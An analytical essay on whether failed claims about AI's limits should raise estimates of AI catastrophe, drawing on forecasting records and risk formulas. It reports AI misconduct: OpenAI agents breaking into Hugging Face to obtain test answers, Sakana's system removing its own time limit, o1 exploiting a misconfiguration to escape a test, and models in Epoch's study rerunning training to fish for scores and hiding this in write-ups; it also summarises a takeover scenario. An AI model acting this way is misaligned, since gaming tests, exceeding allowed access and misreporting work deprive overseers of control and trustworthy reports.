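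| This model is too weak to do serious harm | AI companies, until 2025 | Failed for hacking; unsettled for laboratory biology | The companies: safeguards |

The limits failed to very different degrees, and the one about distance has not failed at all. The last column is more uniform, since only Etzioni's remark about autonomy is a claim about what AI can't do. The companies' move to safeguards is the only change that anyone had promised in advance. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic says it has tightened the restrictions on weapons-related biology in its latest models, and warns that risks will grow with capability unless developers and others act.

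### A new limit: work that nobody has specified

A week after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Kruer (2026) argued in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that language models still need laborious oversight on simple tasks and do well only on tasks close to those in their training. Kruer thinks the main difficulty outside mathematics is saying exactly what counts as success. A model given a loose test may pass it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In Kruer's view, only a rigorous specification by experts can prevent this, and that can cost more than doing the work directly. On a typical project to design a computer processor, specification and validation engineers outnumber designers by about three to one. Famous theorems suit AI best, because mathematicians have spent decades checking the statements and the proof checker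 Lean is very hard to fool.

This is a narrower claim than "models cannot reason", and it fits the evidence that agents do worse at ordinary work than at tasks with a clear measure of success. But Kruer is writing about the price of AI companies, not the danger of AI. Using the claim to dismiss AI risk would require showing that dangerous tasks also need careful specification. Breaking into a computer hardly does, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. What OpenAI's agents did when they went into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a test can also fairly be described as reward hacking, so in that case the weakness Kruer describes caused the harm.

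### An old limit with a new meaning

A critic can also raise the standard for what counts as "reasoning". The Apple study was about whether models reach the right answer. A year later, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discussed how they reach it and called the science "far from settled".

The change is reasonable if wrong reasons sometimes produce wrong answers. A model that has learned to pick the longest option in a multiple-choice test, because that option is usually correct, will do well until someone writes a test with long wrong options. In such cases the new claim predicts failures that researchers can look for. If its defenders say that a model could pass every such test and still not be reasoning, they are repeating Searle's claim about inner states.

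Another way to redefine a limit is to change what counts as the model. In a discussion published by the World Science Festival, one speaker credited most recent progress to the "harness", the ordinary software around a language model, such as loops and Python interpreters. The speaker called this symbolic AI, the older tradition of writing explicit rules, and concluded that making models bigger had not been enough. That may be right about method, and Kambhampati had likewise claimed only that language models can't plan on their own. But the distinction is little help in judging danger, because people deploy the model and the harness together, and a break-in by an agent harms a company just as much whichever part made it possible.

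### Marcus on extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has spent years documenting what language models get wrong. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* with an argument that does not depend on language models' errors. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over or will be soon, and he doesn't think they are superintelligent yet, though he says they presumably will be. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, Marcus says, one would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone who predicts this explain it well, and he thinks such people know next to nothing about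 how wars work.

The critics in the table mostly argue that AI lacks something it would need to be dangerous. Marcus accepts that AI has it but denies that it is enough. His argument is therefore harder to refute with a new benchmark, but it could also survive any amount of progress.

His positive reason is that people are hard to wipe out. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, from July 2025, Marcus recalls saying on a podcast in May that humans are genetically diverse, geographically diverse and remarkably resourceful. Genetic diversity helps because some people usually resist any given disease, and geographic diversity because the disease may never reach a remote island. Both are good defences against a single accident but weaker ones against an opponent that keeps trying. Suppose a disease kills 99% of the people it reaches. If it reached everyone, about 80 million out of 8 billion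 would survive. If surviving one such disease were no help against the next, only about 8,000 people would survive three. The islanders would be safe from all three unless something came looking for them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and drones kill the survivors, a passage that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Marcus's complaint about war is partly fair here, since real campaigns rarely go so smoothly.

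People who fear extinction often reply that nobody can say how a much better chess player will win, only that they will. The reply has some merit, but it would also excuse any other prediction of doom that doesn't explain how the doom would happen. The rules of chess also ensure that checkmate is possible, whereas there may be no way for an AI to kill everyone, however clever it is.

The larger gap is between extinction and existential risk, which also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If a few million people survived under machines they could not remove, Marcus would be right about annihilation, but it would still be an existential catastrophe. In his account of the podcast, catastrophe seemed likely to him and only outright doom seemed "vanishingly unlikely".

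### What Marcus said before

Marcus did once argue that the existential threat was many decades off, in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (December 2014), though he granted that Musk and Hawking had a point. He did not conclude that nobody should act. In an early PBS interview, *In conversation with Gary Marcus on robots and Spike Jonze's Her*, he said that nobody had proved that machines would stay under control, and that work on safety should start sooner rather than later.

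He also made strong claims about what language models could not do. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said that current systems could not really tell what makes sense and that their toxicity was "never going to be solved". In a debate the next year, he pointed out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added one, which GPT-4 could do. His prediction about toxicity has held up better, since Musk's chatbot Grok was still producing praise of Hitler in July 2025.

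By March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, Marcus was arguing explicitly that danger does not depend on great intelligence. His *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* says that the critical variable is often power, meaning access to the world, and that an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Even then he doubted that humans would literally be "wiped from the earth". He had made the argument from human resilience by May 2025, two months before the Olympiad results and more than a year before the Navier–Stokes proof and the Hugging Face break-in. So he came to his present view after GPT-4 learned to count trophies but before the most impressive results.

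Gary Marcus's failed claims about AI's limits matter less than they might, because he has not used such limits to argue that AI is safe. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he says he would bet a lot that language models are running into diminishing returns, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He thinks governments should prepare at once if there is even a 5% chance that he is wrong. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and according to TerraDaily he asked the US Senate that May for an agency to govern AI. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he still called language models unreliable and unprofitable, much as he had since 2023.

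He also thinks a decade of warnings about doom has mainly attracted investors and made the leading AI companies more powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Both complaints are open to the same objection as Ng's similar charge.

### Who would run the power stations?

Three years before Marcus's essay, *Noema* published another argument that assumes superintelligence for the sake of discussion. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that one species has driven another to extinction by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or habitat until it couldn't live there. They argue that none of these applies to AI today. People supply AI's electricity, chips and raw materials, and AI can't maintain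 itself without human help. In their view, a superintelligence would presumably notice this and protect humanity, as people have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen.

Marcus argues that people are hard to kill, while this argument holds that an AI would have a reason to keep them alive, because it would need their work. That is more reassuring about a system that plans far ahead than about one that blunders. An agent that can reach its goal within days doesn't need anyone to repair the power station next year. The argument also shows only that AI would need workers, and people could lose control of their future even if it did.

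Richards and colleagues anticipate the objection that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building what it needs. They answer that the best defence is to combat the manipulation that AI and human scammers already practise, by teaching people about it and developing software against it. This is sensible advice, but it assumes that defences against today's scams would work against something much more persuasive.

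Unlike Marcus, they say what would make their reassurance no longer hold. If mining, shipping, chip-making, construction and the rest of the supply chain were all fully automated, a superintelligence might decide that it didn't need people. They call the steps towards this "checkpoints" and add others, such as governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. They thought full automation unlikely for the foreseeable future because robotics was developing far more slowly than software. Their argument therefore still includes a claim about AI's limits, but it concerns machines in factories and mines, where LeCun's similar doubts have held up fairly well.

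### People who changed their minds

For years the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman agreed with critics who called AI a con, and he thought the young researchers he met who worked on the danger of rogue AI were wasting their talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) explains that he began to doubt the critics when models kept learning things they were supposedly never going to learn. In 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. Bregman reviewed the critics' predictions and decided that they had been wrong about nearly everything. He compared them with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who had predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own. Bregman also cites METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts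 for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

These are good reasons to expect more progress but weaker reasons to expect a catastrophe. A catastrophe also depends on what AI systems will aim at and whether people can stop them, and a correct forecast about web browsing doesn't test either. Bregman also contrasts a critic with a particularly bad record and a forecaster with a particularly good one. But his view of the danger did depend on the limit. He had thought the danger was small because AI wasn't very capable, and he revised that view when he learned that it was more capable than he had thought.

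Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind earlier. In March 2023, Marcus reports, he acknowledged he had started to worry about losing control of self-improving machines. He did not expect it within a year or two, but he told CBS it was reasonable to worry already.

Other people have changed only their forecast dates. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that even he underestimated how fast AI would progress. An earlier date leaves less time to prepare, which may be reason enough to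 worry more. But this change differs from Bregman's, because someone can move their forecast for superintelligence from 2031 to 2028 without changing their view of what it would do.

### Alexander's complaint

In September 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained that alarming signs stop seeming alarming once they appear. His Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* starts with two incidents. In one, an "AI scientist" built by the Japanese startup Sakana ran out of time on a task and edited its own code to remove the time limit. Its coding tool showed a language model errors and asked for fixes, so removing the limit was simply a way to fix the timeout error. In the other, OpenAI asked its o1 model to hack into a protected file but set up the test wrongly, so the file was out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of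 the system that it should not have been able to use, and used it to create a new environment that contained the file. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it reflected key elements of power seeking.

It bothered Alexander that neither incident frightened him. He writes that in 2010 people would have said AI was really dangerous if it lied to users, did things its makers had not programmed, edited its own code or hacked its way out of a test. By 2024 it had done all of these in some form, each time with a dull explanation. He imagines a future in which "everyone knows" that AI systems try to copy themselves across the internet, and people leave the problem to the cybersecurity staff.

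Events in the summer of 2026 partly supported Alexander's prediction that nothing will seem scary after a real AI does it. After the Hugging Face break-in, LeCun blamed a leaky sandbox, which is the sort of explanation Alexander had in mind. But the prediction was too strong, because many people were alarmed. According to ABC News, Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

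Alexander's complaint also covers two different kinds of sign. People once treated chess as a sign of intelligence because they thought only a generally intelligent machine could play it well. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, so chess was a bad sign and people were right to drop it. Alexander accepts this, and says nobody should have concluded that AI had solved intelligence because ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could fool people with a few simple tricks. Breaking out of a test is different because it is itself one of the things people feared. The system still got out, even though a dull explanation may show that this is easy to prevent next time.

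An argument is no weaker because the critic used a different one before. If humanity really is too scattered to wipe out, Marcus is right, no matter when he thought of the argument. The order matters more to readers who can't assess the argument themselves and have to rely on the critic's judgement. A critic who has defended the same conclusion with three different arguments in turn may keep finding better reasons for it, or may be unwilling to give it up whatever happens.

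### Three checks

When a limit falls and a critic turns to another objection, we can check whether the critic had raised it before. The psychologist Steven Pinker does well on this test, despite some bad guesses. Alexander (2026) recalls in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would get past mistakes like the one about the trophies. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. But his main objection to superintelligence in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) is that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate. He argues that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Pinker had said this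 in 2022, before GPT-4, so he did not invent it to cover a failed prediction.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that models that improve at one mental task tend to improve at others.

It also helps to see whether the critic's stated probability of danger moved. If a danger requires an ability, then

P(danger) = P(the ability arrives) × P(danger, given the ability).

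Suppose a critic thinks the ability has a 10% chance of arriving and would then bring a 20% chance of disaster, so the overall risk is 2%. If the ability arrives, the critic should raise the estimate to 20%. A critic who still says 2% must now think the ability brings only a 2% chance of disaster. If they thought so all along, their original estimate should have been 0.2%. They may have since learned something reassuring, but they should be able to say what it was.

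In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reports raising that figure from 3.38% in just over a year. Nobody can know such a number to two decimal places, but the two figures let readers work out that the new evidence would have to be about six times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that is not. Marcus's figure also rose, to about 3% in July 2025. He cited Musk's conduct and poor control over Grok rather than any new AI ability, which fits his view that power matters more than intelligence.

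Critics can also change their minds too late. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out that a consistent reasoner who thinks the danger is small shouldn't be able to predict that the next model will make them much more worried. If they think there is an even chance that the next model will raise their estimate of the danger to 10%, their estimate should already be at least 5%. Critics who have watched several limits fall, and expect more to fall, should already feel some of the worry they expect to feel later.

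A new position is easier to trust if it names something that would refute it. The Noema essay does this by naming automated mines and factories. Kruer comes close by pointing out that software firms still hire weak engineers who would score far below the models on benchmarks. If firms stopped hiring them because the models no longer needed supervision, that would count against Kruer. Pinker's claim that any system is good at some problems and bad at others is true of a pocket calculator and would be true of a superintelligence, so by itself it can't show that AI will stay harmless. Marcus's position is hard to test because only human extinction would clearly refute it.

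### When the people who warn change their dates

The Guardian's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book with Nate Soares, once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Yudkowsky was already writing about the danger of AI before 2010, so he did not turn to it only after the earlier prediction failed. But that failure should have made him less certain that he can foresee the end of the world, and the book's title shows little sign that it did.

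Yudkowsky and Soares now decline to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare themselves to Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions but could not have said exactly when the technology would arrive. This is a fair point about forecasting, but it also means that no passing year can prove them wrong. Their claim would fail if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived, but by then humanity would have taken the risk. Marcus has the same problem in reverse, and both sides could say more about what lesser evidence would change their minds. For Yudkowsky and Soares, one candidate is a method that reliably controls systems somewhat more capable than the people overseeing them.

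They also cite forecasts on the website Metaculus, where the estimated arrival of general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033 over two years. They take this as evidence that experts keep being surprised. Carlsmith's point applies here too, since forecasters who expect to keep moving a date in the same direction should move it all the way at once. But two revisions are too few to show that these forecasters could have known they would keep moving the date earlier.

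Kokotajlo's dates have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo then wrote that progress was slower than in the scenario, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that his revised outlook put superintelligence at around 2034. By November 2026, according to Bregman, the world was five months ahead of the scenario. Such large swings in eighteen months show how uncertain these dates are, but they also show Kokotajlo responding to evidence against him as well as evidence in his favour. Because the scenario describes events month by month, readers can check its account of AI progress as they go. Its account of how AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 depends on further claims about what AI will want and what people will fail to notice, and being right about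 the speed of AI research would do little to confirm them.

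## How far past failures should lower confidence in such an argument

Someone who has seen several claims about AI's limits fail has reason to trust the next one less. How much more danger they should then expect is a separate question, which people who cite the failures often skip.

### Risk when a limit might fail

Let L mean that the limit holds over the period that matters, such as the next ten years. Then

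P(catastrophe) = P(L) × P(catastrophe if L) + (1 − P(L)) × P(catastrophe if not L).

Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the limit holds and 5% if it fails. A critic who is 95% sure of the limit should put the overall risk at

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%.

That is more than three times the risk the critic would report by assuming the limit holds, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the limit fails. At 70% confidence in the limit, the overall risk is about 1.6%.

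Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out the idea in *Probing the Improbable*, while asking whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance has calculated its chance *if the expert's argument is sound*. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe given such a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure. With the same two guesses, Ng's figure of one in 10 million for human extinction would also rise to about one in a million.

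Serious flaws are at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get. Some flaws can't be detected at the time. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Checking his calculations would not have exposed the error, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. A claim that AI can't do something with existing methods can fail in the same way, because its author can't examine a method that nobody has invented.

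This reasoning doesn't make everything look dangerous, even though any argument for safety might be flawed. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world, but nobody has described how it could, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world and the two tiny risks cancel out. People have described how AI could cause a catastrophe, so the risks don't cancel in the same way. But the formula doesn't supply the 5%, so anyone who uses a figure like that has to argue for it separately.

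The correction also lowers the estimates of people who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose someone's argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 20%. The overall risk falls to about 91%, which is still alarming, but the chance of survival rises from 1% to about 9%.

Ord and colleagues' formula covers whether the whole argument is sound, while L covers only the limit. An argument can fail even though the limit holds, because its linking premise is false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this premise is false, and that the risk would then be 5% whether or not the limit holds. The risk if the limit holds rises from 0.1% to 0.59%. With confidence in the limit still at 95%, the overall risk more than doubles, from 0.35% to 0.81%.

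### What the record cannot show

Failed limit claims are evidence about only one term in the formula, P(L). They can't show what a capable AI would do or whether people could stop it. For example, some people wrongly thought that a machine would never beat the world chess champion, but nobody was in danger when one did.

How much the record matters therefore depends on a number that isn't in it. In this table, the risk if the limit holds is always 0.1%.

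| Risk if the limit fails | 95% sure of the limit | 70% sure | 30% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.11% | 0.16% | 0.24% |
| 5% | 0.35% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 12% | 28% |

A critic in the top row can concede nearly every failed prediction and hardly change their mind about the danger. Marcus is roughly in this position about extinction, since he expects superintelligence but thinks people would survive it. Someone in the bottom row is reassured almost entirely by their confidence in the limit, so each failure should worry them a good deal.

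In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning. These judgments are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

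### A halt in progress as one of four routes to safety

Critics who rely on a limit sometimes write as though everything depended on it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive AI, and a limit on what AI can do is only one of them:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody can build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
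- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to such AI.
- **Alignment:** people build it, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of that by multiplying the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

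In the earlier formula, the last three routes determine the risk if the limit fails. At 50% each, that risk is 12.5%. Someone who thought a technical plateau 90% likely would put the overall risk at 1.25%. If they gave up on the plateau completely, their estimate would rise to 12.5% but no higher, because the other three layers of protection would remain.

Cappelen and colleagues use the same method to show how much optimists have to believe. If there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves us, there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the overall risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together must then work more than 75% of the time. An optimist who gives every route a 90% chance gets a risk of one in 10,000, and a pessimist who gives every route 10% gets 66%. They think the optimist's figures are unreasonably high, given the problems they find with each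 route, and they put the risk at 5% or more.

That conclusion depends on how one divides up the future. With six routes to survival at 50% each, the risk would be 1.6%, though nothing in the world had changed. Starting from 50% is therefore less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on the number of routes. The method is better for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the risk.

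Cappelen and colleagues' definition of a technical plateau is much stronger than the limits that critics usually cite. A plateau has to rule out misuse by terrorists as well as AI that escapes control, and it has to last for a few thousand years. So an inability to plan would not count if people could still use the system to make a devastating weapon, and a limit that lasted thirty years would not count either. Cappelen and colleagues accept that doubts about whether language models can learn to plan, or whether there is enough data to train them, may be relevant to the next few decades, but they think those doubts are less relevant to the next few millennia.

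A critic can strengthen an argument by adding a second reason to think the danger is small. If the limit and the second reason each have a 30% chance of failing, and they are independent, the chance that both fail is only 9%. But "AI can't plan" and "AI can't do long tasks alone" are not independent, since the same advance in training could end both. If they always fail together, the chance that both fail stays at 30%. A ban or a well-tested off-switch would be a better second reason, because neither depends on AI research going slowly.

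### What forecasters expected of AI

The best evidence about P(L) comes from forecasts recorded before the outcome was known. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the first 38 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those questions concerned AI's results on demanding tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

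| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than either group expected on all four, and the people with the best general record in forecasting, on subjects such as elections and wars, were further off.

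A forecaster who divides 100% among ten possible scores can't give much to any of them, so a low probability for what happened isn't always a mistake. The difference between the groups is more informative. One burst of progress in language models lies behind all four results, so counting them as a single surprise is closer to the truth, and that favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, one could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. A person who had trusted both groups equally should now lean towards the experts, but not dismiss the superforecasters.

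AI researchers themselves underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd reports that in December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published its solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something of the kind in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd admits that he himself had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

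Todd's scoring of eighteen months of forecasts, published in October 2026, finds the same tendency to underestimate AI progress in almost every group. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Of the groups he compares, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

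He gives one reason for the errors that also explains why limits can seem to disappear suddenly. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2.5% and doubles every six months is 10% after a year, when a critic can fairly say that AI fails the test nine times out of ten. Eighteen months later, at the same rate of improvement, the score is 80%.

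Forecasters did much better on questions about AI's wider effects. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Forecasters mainly underestimated benchmark scores, revenue and progress in mathematics, so those errors are weaker grounds for doubting a claim that AI won't soon transform hospitals or run a factory.

### Why the discount should stay moderate

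The tournament also showed almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. If the more accurate forecasters had been consistently more or less afraid of AI than the others, that would have been a reason to share their view.

The test had limited statistical power. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill that could correlate with anything else. The test is still a reason not to conclude that people are wrong about extinction just because they were wrong about the Olympiad.

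Forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least thirty times too high. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Predictions that something won't happen yet are often right, and a critic who makes them about AI may be right many times before being wrong.

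People who expected very fast progress have also been wrong. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the first year of *AI 2027*, a scenario both had helped create. It found that the measurable parts had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. The scenario had the best score on a version of the programming test SWE-bench reaching 85% by the middle of 2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, slightly exceeded the prediction. A reader who had relied on the scenario's dates instead of the critics' would have made a smaller mistake in the opposite direction.

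Memory distorts the record too. Suppose people have made 100 claims about what AI would not do by a certain date, and 80 of them held. Failed claims make better stories, so perhaps half of the failures get retold, but only one in ten of the successes. The public then hears about ten failures and eight successes, and concludes that such claims usually fail, even though four out of five held. The limits best known today, including the six in this history, are well known partly because of what happened to them. The tournament avoids this problem because its organisers chose the questions in 2022.

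A large discount is harsh on the critic. Suppose a critic is 95% sure of a limit, and you think the critic's judgement about AI either deserves that confidence or is no better than a coin toss. To lower the 95% to 70%, you have to think the coin toss is the more likely of the two. If you think there is an 80% chance that the critic's judgement is good, the figure falls only to 86%, and the risk in the first example rises from 0.35% to about 0.8%. A critic who has repeatedly been wrong on similar questions may deserve the larger discount, but someone making a first claim, with a clear argument and a date attached, probably doesn't.

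### Can AI do AI research unaided?

The most important claim about AI's limits that had not been disproved by the end of 2026 is that AI cannot do AI research unaided. That is, no system can choose an idea, develop it, test it and report the result as well as a good professional without correction along the way. The claim matters because AI that could do this might speed up its own improvement, which is one reason Cappelen and colleagues doubt there will be a technical plateau.

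Epoch AI tested the claim directly by giving two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asking each to invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

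Both models also misreported their work. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Claude Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. A person would have to check everything such a researcher produced, and this checking is a large part of the help that "unaided" rules out. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still could not match it.

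The standard was hard in one respect, because the human method was a published success and most failed ideas go unpublished. A capable researcher given the same 3,000 hours and told to match a particular good paper might well end up with nothing too. One attempt per model on one problem is therefore weaker evidence about ability than the 15% suggests, though the misleading write-ups are harder to excuse.

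In July, Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Models did better on Epoch's everyday work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models earned 65% of the available marks. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job.

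The AI companies' own figures seem to suggest the opposite. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen reported in November that OpenAI's agents also complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. But people still set the company's priorities and decide which results to pursue.

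Between August and October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Their central estimate was that models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

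A doubling may understate how much AI is helping. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, works backwards from it. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power has grown at its usual rate, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding methods in turn takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, then

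rate of discovery = √(labour × computing),

and getting two to three times the discoveries from the same computing takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

A tenfold speed-up and Epoch's 15% can both be right, because they measure different things. If AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, the work goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. With *s* at 90%, research is ten times as fast, even though AI still can't do it unaided. The remaining tenth could require exactly the skills Epoch's models lacked, such as picking ideas worth trying and reporting when one has failed.

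So in late 2026 the limit still holds as stated, but researchers with very good AI assistants might make AI progress too fast for anyone to manage before any AI can work alone. If that is the outcome people fear, the risk if the limit holds is well above the 0.1% in the first example.

### The same claim over one year and over five

Whether to trust the claim also depends on how long it has to hold. Over the year to December 2027, the evidence is mixed but on balance favours it. The 2026 tests showed large gaps, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher only by March 2028, still under human supervision. However, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within that time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's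 internal data and gets nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even people who worry about AI had guessed low. But nine months earlier, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that AI's contribution to AI research was behind their scenario. Two surprises in opposite directions are a reason for wide uncertainty, and anyone who had fully corrected for the earlier one would have been less prepared for the later one.

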